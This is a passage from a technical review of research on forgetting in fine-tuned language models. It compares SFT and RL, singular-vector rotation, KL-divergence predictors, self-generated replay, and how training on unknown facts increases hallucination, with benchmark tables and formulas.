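Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more ordinary training data. They fine-tuned Qwen models on Open-R1, a set of mathematics problems with long worked solutions, and then trained them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on other mathematics problems. For the OOD tests, they used IFEval and a safety test, as well as four question sets: GPQA on graduate-level science, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA on many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA on common misconceptions. The table gives the scores of Qwen-2.5-7B in percent.

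| Benchmark | Best checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| IFEval | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| SuperGPQA | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

The "best checkpoint" here is the model before any fine-tuning, so these results show no early peak like the one in the card game. The difference is plausible because most of the early gain in the game came from learning an answer format, while the Qwen model could already answer benchmark questions.

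RL restored almost none of the instruction-following lost during SFT, even though the average score regained 85 percent of its loss. On IFEval's 541 prompts, the scores correspond to 332 correct answers before training, 282 after SFT and 283 after RL. The average recovered mainly because scores on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA rose above their original levels. If gains beyond the original levels did not count, the average after RL would be 53.2, and RL would have restored only half of the loss.

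*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later paper with the same corresponding author, reports what appear to be the same runs with four answers per question instead of one. The average score for Qwen-2.5-7B was 54.1 before training, 52.7 after SFT and 55.2 after RL. The RL model scored slightly higher on average than the original, which weakens the claim that RL only restores what SFT has damaged. But the model's IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.5 during SFT and then to 52.8 during RL.

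The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B gives the clearest evidence on the length of training. Jin and colleagues tested it at five checkpoints during SFT, and its IFEval score fell each time, from 54.2 percent before training to 51.8 at checkpoint 200, 47.3 at 600, 44.5 at 1,400, 42.9 at 1,800 and 39.4 at 2,400. Running RL from any of these checkpoints changed the score by less than two points. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 59.9 to 49.4 by checkpoint 600 and then stayed at about that level. Longer SFT therefore continued to damage instruction-following after the TruthfulQA score had largely stopped falling.

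Training on the card game did not have this effect. Llama's IFEval score was 27 percent at the best checkpoint, at the end of SFT and after RL, while Qwen's rose from 63 to 67 and then 70 percent. Some other abilities did decline. Llama's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 81 to 62 percent during SFT and recovered only to 69 percent after RL. The type of training data seems to matter as much here as it did in Ren and colleagues' runs.

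RL without any SFT could do far more damage. After 400 steps of RL alone, Qwen-2.5-7B's safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 percent and its GPQA score from 33.9 to 15.2, although its IFEval score fell only from 61.4 to 59.0. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model without enough skill at the task receives poor reward signals. That explanation seems incomplete, because this model already solved about half of the problems from AMC, a school mathematics competition, before RL.

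### Rotation of singular vectors

To find out what changes inside the model, Jin and colleagues analysed its weight matrices. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and singular value decomposition breaks this operation into separate channels:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

Each channel picks out one pattern in the input, multiplies it by a number and produces a pattern in the output. The multiplier is the channel's singular value, listed in Σ. The input and output patterns are its singular vectors, which are columns of V and U respectively. Training can change the multiplier, or it can rotate the singular vectors, which changes the patterns the channel connects. For example, a channel that responds only to the first of two input numbers has the input vector (1, 0). If that vector rotates by 10 degrees, it becomes (0.98, 0.17), and the channel also responds slightly to the second number.

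The singular values hardly changed during SFT or RL, while the singular vectors rotated. This rotation is only correlated with the decline in OOD accuracy. The amount of rotation doesn't explain much, because in the matrix that Jin and colleagues plotted, the curves for SFT and RL were almost identical, even though SFT lowered OOD accuracy and RL raised it. Singular vectors can also rotate a long way when two singular values are close together, even if the matrix has barely changed.

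The restoration experiments go further because they alter the model and measure the result. Jin and colleagues took the model from the end of SFT and restored the singular values from its best OOD checkpoint. Accuracy hardly changed under either rule. Restoring the singular vectors instead changed accuracy much more. Llama regained accuracy under the new rule when they restored either the vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers or the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values. Restoring more vectors erased what the model had learned about the training rule. Qwen's accuracy under the new rule changed little in any of these tests.

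In the draft, Jin and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the singular vectors of models trained with RL with those from the end of SFT. Llama's accuracy under the new rule dropped from 16.2 to 10.6 percent, but Qwen's dropped only from 19.8 to 19.0 percent, a difference of about two hands. They present these results in the draft as causal proof that the directions found by RL are essential.

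These interventions show that the difference between the checkpoints lies in the singular vectors, but this almost follows from the first finding. If two checkpoints have nearly the same singular values, restoring all the old vectors nearly restores the old weights, and with them the old model's abilities. The partial restorations are more informative because they suggest which layers and channels matter, though this evidence comes mainly from one model. None of these experiments shows that rotation during training causes forgetting.

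A better test is to limit rotation during training. In a first attempt on the card game, Jin and colleagues removed the part of each update that would affect the leading singular vectors. At checkpoint 800, accuracy under the new rule was 11.5 percent with this protection and 6.0 percent without it, and accuracy under the training rule was also slightly higher with protection. Protection slowed the decline under the new rule but did not prevent it, and by checkpoint 1,200 accuracy had fallen to 7.7 percent with protection and 4.7 percent without it.

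*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses a softer method, which adds a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

penalty = λ · ‖Uₖᵀ (W − W₀) Vₖ‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, W is the current one, and Uₖ and Vₖ contain the k leading singular vectors of the original. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when training changes how the matrix connects its leading input and output patterns, and does not apply to other changes. With k set to 768, the method took 6 percent more computing time than ordinary SFT.

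The paper tested this on Open-R1 mathematics, with 12 epochs for two Qwen models and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B. With four answers per question, Qwen-2.5-7B's OOD average after SFT was 53.4 with the penalty and 52.7 without it, and Qwen-2.5-3B's was 42.8 with it and 41.1 without. Before training, the two averages were 54.1 and 47.3. Both Qwen models also did slightly better at mathematics with the penalty. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B's IFEval score after SFT from 54.5 to 58.3, but most of that advantage disappeared after RL, when the scores were 52.8 without the penalty and 54.1 with it. Llama had little forgetting to prevent, because ordinary SFT raised its OOD average from 41.6 to 43.3.

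This experiment changes training itself, but it still does not show that rotation specifically is the cause. In the paper's tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, the OOD average, now measured from one answer per question, rose from 51.1 with no protected directions to 52.9 with 256, 53.2 with 768 and 54.6 with 2,048. With all 3,584 protected, it was 55.2, almost exactly the original 55.3, but the penalty then keeps every weight close to its original value, whatever the direction of the change.

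That full protection limited learning: the model scored 37.1 in mathematics, against 39.2 for the version with 768 directions. Protecting the leading directions may therefore be a better compromise, but the results would fit equally well if forgetting depended on how far the weights move overall. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to protect the same number of randomly chosen directions and see whether the model forgets more.

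## New tasks learned at the cost of old ones

Researchers have tried to predict forgetting from measures of how far training moves a model. The simplest is the number of training steps, which Kalajdzievski (2024) included in a formula proposed in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. Later researchers instead measured how far the model's outputs had moved from the original model's, and they disagree about whether that distance causes forgetting or only accompanies it.

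### A formula that includes steps

Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA on one of two datasets, for 260 steps of 32 examples each. The first, OpenOrca, consists of instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second came from 100 news articles from September 2023, which the model could not have seen in pretraining. LoRA's rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, varied between runs from 8 to 256. No run repeated an example, so each news run used 8,320 different examples, or about 83 per article. These examples must have been very short or have overlapped.

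To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski ran the models on Wikipedia text and treated the original model's prediction of each next token as the correct answer. Forgetting is the fine-tuned model's average loss on those predictions. This measure is closely related to KL divergence, but it is not zero before fine-tuning, because even the original model gives its own predictions a probability below 1.

Forgetting rose in an almost straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

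OpenOrca: forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss

News: forgetting = 3.13 − 1.06 × fine-tuning loss

A fall of 0.1 in the OpenOrca loss therefore came with 0.17 more forgetting. The lines account for 94.5 and 97.4 percent of the variation in forgetting, a share known as R². Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting directly to the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of steps, N. With some of the constants combined, the formula is

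forgetting = s − c · [ (a/P)^α + (b/N)^β ]^ρ

It is a shifted power law. Doubling N always multiplies the term (b/N)^β by the same factor, and s shifts the whole curve.

| Constant | OpenOrca | News |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.986 | 1.085 |
| c | 0.00347 | 0.00297 |
| a | 388,000 | 11,000 |
| α | 0.0351 | 0.0458 |
| b | 23.6 | 97.8 |
| β | 0.1468 | 0.1044 |
| ρ | 7.69 | 7.60 |

At rank 8, LoRA trains about 20 million parameters of this model. (The paper's appendix gives 640 million, which is the count for rank 256.) On OpenOrca, the parameter term is then 0.87, and the step term is 0.81 after 100 steps and 0.73 after 200:

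100 steps: 0.986 − 0.00347 × 1.680^7.69 = 0.80

200 steps: 0.986 − 0.00347 × 1.602^7.69 = 0.86

The fine-tuned model assigns the original model's predictions a geometric mean probability of about 45 percent after 100 steps and 42 percent after 200. Doubling the trained parameters instead of the steps would add only 0.02 to forgetting. On the news data, doubling the steps raises forgetting from 0.91 to 0.96. Each further doubling adds less, about 0.04 between 200 and 400 steps on OpenOrca, although the data end at step 260. The formula does not work for very short runs. At step 1 it gives a negative value, which this measure cannot take, and Kalajdzievski excluded the first 50 steps from the fit.

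Kalajdzievski concludes that early stopping cannot avoid forgetting. A model stopped at step 100 has forgotten less than one stopped at step 200, but only because it has learned less, and both lie on the same line relating forgetting to learning. This holds for the training setup in these runs, which all used the same optimiser and batch size, with no reported variation in the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues got a much better trade-off between learning and forgetting by changing the learning rate and batch size.

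The straight line also fit poorly for other ways of choosing which weights to train, such as training only the top three layers. Its R² across these runs was 0.19, because it predicted too little forgetting for some methods. The formula with P and N still had an R² of 0.87.

### Answers lost and gained

A benchmark score can hide much of this change. Kalajdzievski tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning on OpenOrca. Accuracy fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, but the model gave the same answer both times to just 67.2 percent of the questions. Up to 17 percent of its answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to 15 percent from wrong to right. The true figures are lower if some answers changed from one wrong option to another. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would also subtract about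 7 points from the right-to-wrong figure.

Harmon and colleagues also count the answers that change from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. They applied both counts to models at several stages of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Continued pretraining on a specialised subject caused moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Turning a base model into an instruction-following or reasoning model caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger gains in mathematics and logic. When developers trained an instruction-following model further, losses and gains were both small if they used little data, and results were mixed if they used more. Losses in ordinary post-training are usually modest, and far smaller than some that occur when researchers train a small model hard on a single task.

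### Distance from the original model

Models fine-tuned for similar lengths of time can forget very different amounts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT, they used mathematics answers from DeepSeek R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, both much larger models. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

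Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, including one or two epochs of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and tested them on six benchmarks of abilities the models had before this training. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp fall in these scores. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their older abilities at first, then lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

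Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, averaged over prompts from the new task. They put the original model first in the formula, the order that gave 0.51 in the yes-or-no example at the start. It is surprising that changes on the new task predict losses on old ones. A developer can therefore compute the figure during training without any data from the old tasks. In the language models, a quadratic curve fitted to the results had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates.

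They tested the idea more thoroughly on a small image classifier. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different sets of answers were fully correct. Across about 500 runs and mid-run checkpoints for each method, the R² was 0.96, and SFT and RL fell on the same curve.

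The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. Changes in the network's internal activations had an R² of 0.52 to 0.55. The rotation experiments left open whether forgetting depends on how far the weights move overall. In this network, it depended more on how far the outputs moved.

### The oracle test

RL and SFT differ in several ways, so a good correlation between distance and forgetting doesn't show that distance causes the forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues kept SFT and changed only its labels. For each digit image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's. They then drew training labels from this distribution, which they call the oracle distribution.

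Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.12 and each odd digit 0.08. The closest fully correct distribution gives each even digit 0.2, and its KL divergence from the original is ln(0.2/0.12), or 0.51. A developer could also label every even image "0". That is just as correct, but it puts all the probability on one digit, so the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or 2.12. Both figures put the new distribution first. With the original first, both would be infinite, because both new distributions give the odd digits a probability of exactly zero, which a trained network never quite does.

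SFT on the oracle labels preserved more of the clothing task than RL did, whereas SFT on arbitrary correct labels preserved less. Both kinds of SFT used the same training method and range of run lengths, so neither the method nor the number of steps can explain the difference between them. The effect of additional steps seems to depend on how far they move the model's outputs, so a long run towards a target near the model's original outputs can do less damage than a short run towards a distant one.

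An analysis of single training steps supports the same conclusion. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each update with the direction that would raise the loss on clothing fastest. Updates that changed the outputs on digits more also tended to point more in that direction. The researchers do not know why a larger change on the new task disturbs old abilities, and they ran the oracle test only on the small network.

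Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof for RL. If a model samples answers from its current probabilities and keeps only the correct ones, the result is the fully correct distribution closest to those probabilities, measured with the new distribution first. Under certain conditions, repeating this leads to the fully correct model closest to the starting one. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee it.

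### Answers from the model itself

The proof suggests an easy substitute for the oracle in language models, which is to sample answers from the original model and use the correct ones for SFT. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) call this Self-SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, they compared it with GRPO and with SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for two epochs on one of three tasks: following IFEval-style instructions, answering questions from MMLU (a test of general knowledge) or playing Countdown, the number game mentioned earlier. They then measured the average drop in performance on the other two tasks, mathematics and two safety tests.

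SFT on the larger model's answers most clearly hurt performance on other tests. When Llama-3.1-8B learned Countdown this way, it gained 25.5 points on the game and lost 36.4 on the other tests. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tests. The difference between the methods was smaller when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on instructions. It gained 24.2 points and lost 5.6 with SFT, and gained 17.0 and lost 0.2 with GRPO.

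Self-SFT also caused severe forgetting. The table shows, for the two smallest models, the KL divergence from the original model and then the drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
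| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The training answers came from a distribution close to the original model, but the trained models did not stay close to that model, so this result need not count against the oracle idea. Llama 1B moved nearly ten times as far with Self-SFT on MMLU as with GRPO. A likely reason is that the dataset contained at most five sampled answers per question. Over two epochs, a model can learn those wordings and give much less probability to other answers that it would also have written. If so, sampling answers from a nearby distribution is not enough to keep a model close to the original, because training can move it past that distribution.

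Forgetting also depends on the learning rate. Self-SFT caused less forgetting in ten epochs at a tenth of the default rate than in two epochs at the default, but the model was also less accurate on the new task.

Chen and colleagues then sampled fresh answers from the current model at the start of every epoch. They continued this iterative SFT until accuracy on the new task was similar to or higher than that of ordinary SFT. Iterative SFT caused little or no forgetting, even though it ran for more epochs than the two-epoch runs on fixed answers, which caused heavy forgetting. They conclude that RL preserves old abilities mainly because it uses on-policy data, which the model writes during training, and that this data need not be renewed at every step.

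They also ruled out some other explanations. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that does not compare answers with one another, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little in most cases. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar result on chemistry. An RL variant that trained only on the model's correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also trained on wrong answers behaved like SFT.

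To explain why on-policy data help, Chen and colleagues simulated a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model learned from outside samples, as in SFT, it moved probability away from the old curve to cover the new target, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. When it learned from its own samples, only the curve for the new task moved, but the model still forgot if the target was further away. With a single curve for both old and new knowledge, learning from its own samples caused slightly more forgetting than SFT (0.70 against 0.64), so the advantage depends on the model being able to keep old and new behaviour separate.

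### A disagreement over KL divergence

Chen and colleagues question whether KL divergence predicts forgetting as well as Shenfeld and colleagues claim. Across the 18 results in the table, the correlation between divergence and forgetting is 0.52, an R² of only 0.27. However, this calculation mixes tasks with very different scales. Divergences on Countdown are often ten or more times those on the other tasks, but the forgetting is not correspondingly greater. When the same figures are split by task, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions, 0.90 for MMLU and 0.90 for Countdown. Each of these correlations rests on only six results, but they suggest that KL divergence predicts forgetting much better within one task than across tasks.

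Even within a task, most of the correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. KL divergence separates safe training from damaging training better than it ranks two damaging runs. In four of the six rows, the SFT variant with the larger divergence forgot less. Qwen 1.5B's divergence on MMLU was three times as large after SFT on the larger model's answers as after SFT on its own, yet it lost 2 points less. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so small differences may be noise, but a threefold difference is less likely to be.

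Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, attribute the forgetting to the choice of teacher. They used RL to improve a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then used the improved model as a teacher for the original. SFT on this teacher's answers lowered the student's MMLU score by less than 0.5 points. SFT on answers to the same problems from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far stronger model, lowered it by more than 2 points.

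They also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as feedback. With the RL-trained teacher, this also lowered scores on old tasks by less than 0.5 points, but it brought no further gain in accuracy. On Countdown, SFT on the RL-trained teacher's answers also generalised to larger numbers about as well as the teacher. SFT on ground-truth solutions did much worse, so the finding that SFT memorised and RL generalised in the card game may depend partly on where the SFT answers came from.

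Zhang and colleagues argue that the result depends on whether the student could in principle represent the teacher's behaviour. A copy of the student improved by RL meets that condition, while a much larger model may not. But the copy is also likely to be closer to the student in KL divergence, and the experiment changes both factors at once. Shenfeld and colleagues would predict the same result from KL divergence alone. In their image experiment, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and retaining old ones.

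All three groups agree that the source of the training answers matters more than whether the method is called SFT or RL, but they differ on what makes a source safe. Shenfeld and colleagues say the answers should be close to what the original model would produce, Chen and colleagues say the current model should generate new ones as training proceeds, and Zhang and colleagues say they should come from a teacher that the student can fully imitate. Chen and colleagues also found that SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. A fixed set of answers can therefore be safe if it comes from RL, and generating new answers during training helps but is not essential. None of the three groups explains why training on the original model's own correct answers does more harm than training on those of its RL-trained version.

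### Replay of the model's own text

All these methods limit forgetting by controlling what the model learns from the new task. Replay controls the old outputs directly, by mixing earlier material into fine-tuning. Developers often lack the original training data, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that a model can generate a substitute. They add a term to the training loss:

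total loss = loss on the new task + λ · KL(original‖fine-tuned), measured on replay text

The penalty grows as the fine-tuned model's predictions on the replay text move further from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still change its predictions on the new task.

In one experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics for several epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at mathematics but worse at predicting general text. LoRA produced a smaller gain in mathematics and more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Using a KL penalty with replay text led to the least forgetting, whether the text was real or generated by the model itself.

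Marek and colleagues also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To produce replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document and let it continue. It wrote scientific abstracts, stories and code, much like pretraining data. Penalising changes in the model's behaviour on this text almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of knowledge and science. The same penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining data, but training on that data without the penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay. They suggest that the unfamiliar text gave the model another distribution to learn.

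Kalajdzievski found that the loss reached on the new task nearly determined the amount of forgetting, but with replay a model can reach the same loss and forget much less. If a penalty on different text can prevent forgetting, then divergence on the new task cannot by itself be the cause. It is more plausibly a good predictor of forgetting in ordinary training, where nothing keeps the model's old outputs from changing. Marek and colleagues did not measure divergence on the new task, so a direct test is still missing.

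In the same paper, Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models on English until all reached the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until all reached a second fixed loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps needed and left forgetting the same, because each step moved the model half as far. Replay removed much of the need for low rates, because with it a model could be trained at a high rate and still preserve its English.

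### How long the original model trained

The same fine-tuning run can damage one model more than another, possibly because the first was pretrained for longer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. "Overtrained" in the title refers to long pretraining, not long fine-tuning.

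To explain the result, Springer and colleagues argue that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights as pretraining continues, so a change of a given size does more harm. They found this effect both when they fine-tuned models and when they added random noise to the weights. If they are right, longer pretraining improves a model before fine-tuning begins but leaves it less able to tolerate fine-tuning steps.

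Marek and colleagues found a similar pattern but attribute it instead to a model's limited room for information. They cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so their 6-million-parameter model can store roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with a version trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With the KL penalty, the briefly trained version learned Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

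With a still larger penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss in Spanish even after 100 epochs. A lack of spare capacity explains this more directly than sensitivity alone, because a sensitive model with capacity to spare should still be able to learn through small, careful changes. However, a strong penalty could also make training too slow to reach the target in 100 epochs.

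Another experiment by Marek and colleagues fits the sensitivity explanation better. They pretrained models of the same size to the same loss with different learning rates, and the ones pretrained at higher rates forgot less during fine-tuning. The models were equally good at English, so a difference in stored information is unlikely to be the main reason. High learning rates are known to produce weights that tolerate small changes better. Sensitivity and lack of room could both contribute to forgetting, with lack of room mattering most in very small models.

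Evidence on model size is also mixed. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry runs on Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, SFT showed the same trade-off at every size. The two results are not directly comparable. Marek and colleagues matched models on pretraining loss, which larger models reach with fewer tokens, while the Qwen models were finished products that also differed in initial ability.

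It is unclear how far the results from 6-million-parameter models apply to OLMo-1B, which was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 17,000 for the most heavily trained small model. The 2.3-trillion-token version of OLMo-1B is also a checkpoint from the longer run, so the two versions differ in how far the learning rate had fallen as well as in the number of tokens. Because the pretraining learning rate affects later forgetting, the extra tokens may not account for the whole difference.

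## New facts and more false answers

The forgetting described so far mostly came from teaching a model a new task. Fine-tuning data can also contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Researchers suspected that training on such facts encourages a model to hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* and found that the harm depends heavily on how long training lasts.

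### Known facts first, unknown facts later

The study used PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023, and EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns facts from Wikipedia into short questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The test was closed-book, so the model had to answer from memory, without documents or a search engine.

Before fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups. The model's most likely answer was always right for "highly known" facts, sometimes right for "maybe known" facts, and never right for "weakly known" facts, though the model occasionally answered these correctly when it sampled at random. It never gave the correct answer for "unknown" facts.

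The researchers then built training sets with different shares of unknown facts. Each set had 6,142 examples, and each run lasted 50 epochs at a batch size of 128, or about 2,400 steps. Because the sets were the same size, the number of updates didn't depend on the share of unknown facts.

The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on a separate development set usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. As it fitted the rest, its accuracy on other questions fell. When half of the training facts were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0 percent at the early-stopping point and 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent. (The scores look low because the test also includes facts the model never knew.)

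Gekhman and colleagues also removed the unknown facts from each set and trained again on what was left. At the early-stopping point, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown facts did better, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts in the full set. Unknown facts therefore did little harm in a short run, but they were not useful either, since the all-unknown set scored lower even with early stopping (37.5 against 43.0).

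To separate the effects of the two kinds of fact, they fitted a linear model to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

The formula predicts accuracy from K, the number of known training facts the model has fitted so far divided by the size of the training set, and U, the same fraction for unknown facts. When half the training facts are unknown, U can rise by at most 0.5, which lowers the predicted accuracy by 4.15 points. The observed fall was 4.2 points. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy.

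For questions about kinds of fact absent from the training data, the two coefficients shrink to 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are can thus make a model worse at naming a company's founder, but the effect is less than half as large. The regression shows only a correlation, so the runs without unknown facts are stronger evidence that these facts cause the decline.

### From 240 to 1,920 examples

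Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training examples instead in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for one epoch. The training questions covered ten topics about locations. The in-domain test used new questions on the same topics, and the out-of-domain test used the 14 other topics in EntityQuestions.

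Ye and colleagues sorted facts into five groups by how often the original model completed them correctly in 210 attempts, and trained separate models on each group. The test score is the average accuracy over the same five groups, so facts the model rarely got right count as much as those it usually got right. For the Llama 3 models, accuracy rose as the number of training examples grew from 60 to 240, and then often fell with more examples. The table shows the in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy of Llama-3-8B in percent. The "restored" columns are for the 1,920-example model after the researchers reset a fifth of its weights to their original values.

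| Correct completions before training | In-domain, 240 | In-domain, 1,920 | In-domain, restored | Out-of-domain, 240 | Out-of-domain, 1,920 | Out-of-domain, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
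| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 53.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 14 percent, but that figure compares 240 partly known facts with 1,920 facts the model never got right. With the same kind of fact in both sets, the loss averaged 8.9 points over repeated runs. Adding examples of the best-known facts slightly improved both scores, so more data is not harmful in itself. The Llama 2 models scored highest with other numbers of facts, so the figure of 240 does not apply to all models.

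These runs cannot separate the effect of more new facts from the effect of more training steps, because both increase together. At a batch size of 8, 240 examples take 30 steps and 1,920 take 240. Training on the same 240 examples eight times would also take 240 steps, but without adding new facts. Gekhman and colleagues used training sets of equal size, so their results are better evidence that unknown facts do harm beyond that of the extra steps.

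The results from Ye and colleagues raise a doubt about the timing, however. After training on 1,920 never-known facts, Llama-3-8B could answer only 16.6 percent of those questions, yet its in-domain accuracy had already dropped by about ten points. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, likewise found that fine-tuning on new individuals rapidly lowered accuracy on individuals from pretraining, while the model learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing in old facts only partly helped. A model can thus lose old answers well before it has mastered the new ones, so stopping before it memorises them may not prevent the loss.

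### Undoing changes to the weights

Ye and colleagues ranked the weights by relative change (the size of the change divided by the original value) and restored those that had changed most. Restoring 20 percent of the weights removed over 90 percent of the total relative change and recovered almost all of the in-domain accuracy lost to never-known facts. The model also kept most of what it had learned from those facts, as its accuracy on them fell only from 16.6 to 15.2 percent.

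The conclusion that up to 90 percent of the updates are unnecessary is based on relative change, which exaggerates the importance of very small weights. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, whereas one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of only 0.1, although it moved 50 times as far. The reset weights may therefore account for much less than 90 percent of the total absolute change.

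The method also fails when too many weights are reset. When Ye and colleagues reset 40 percent of the weights, in-domain accuracy fell to 6.9 percent for the model trained on facts in the 50–75 percent group, and at 60 percent every model failed. A developer would need a suitable test to choose how many weights to reset. Because the method restores original weights, it could also restore facts that fine-tuning had erased, so its success does not show that the fine-tuned model still held them.

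### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause of the decline. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training data. Accuracy peaked at 93 percent within one or two epochs, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the unknown facts. When the model was trained only on the known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96 percent. Training for many epochs was therefore not enough by itself to cause the decline.

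Training on known facts did lower accuracy on one group, the weakly known facts, from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent. In the run with unknown facts, accuracy on this group stayed near 14 percent. A test limited to well-known facts would miss this loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising easily recalled facts makes harder ones less accessible.

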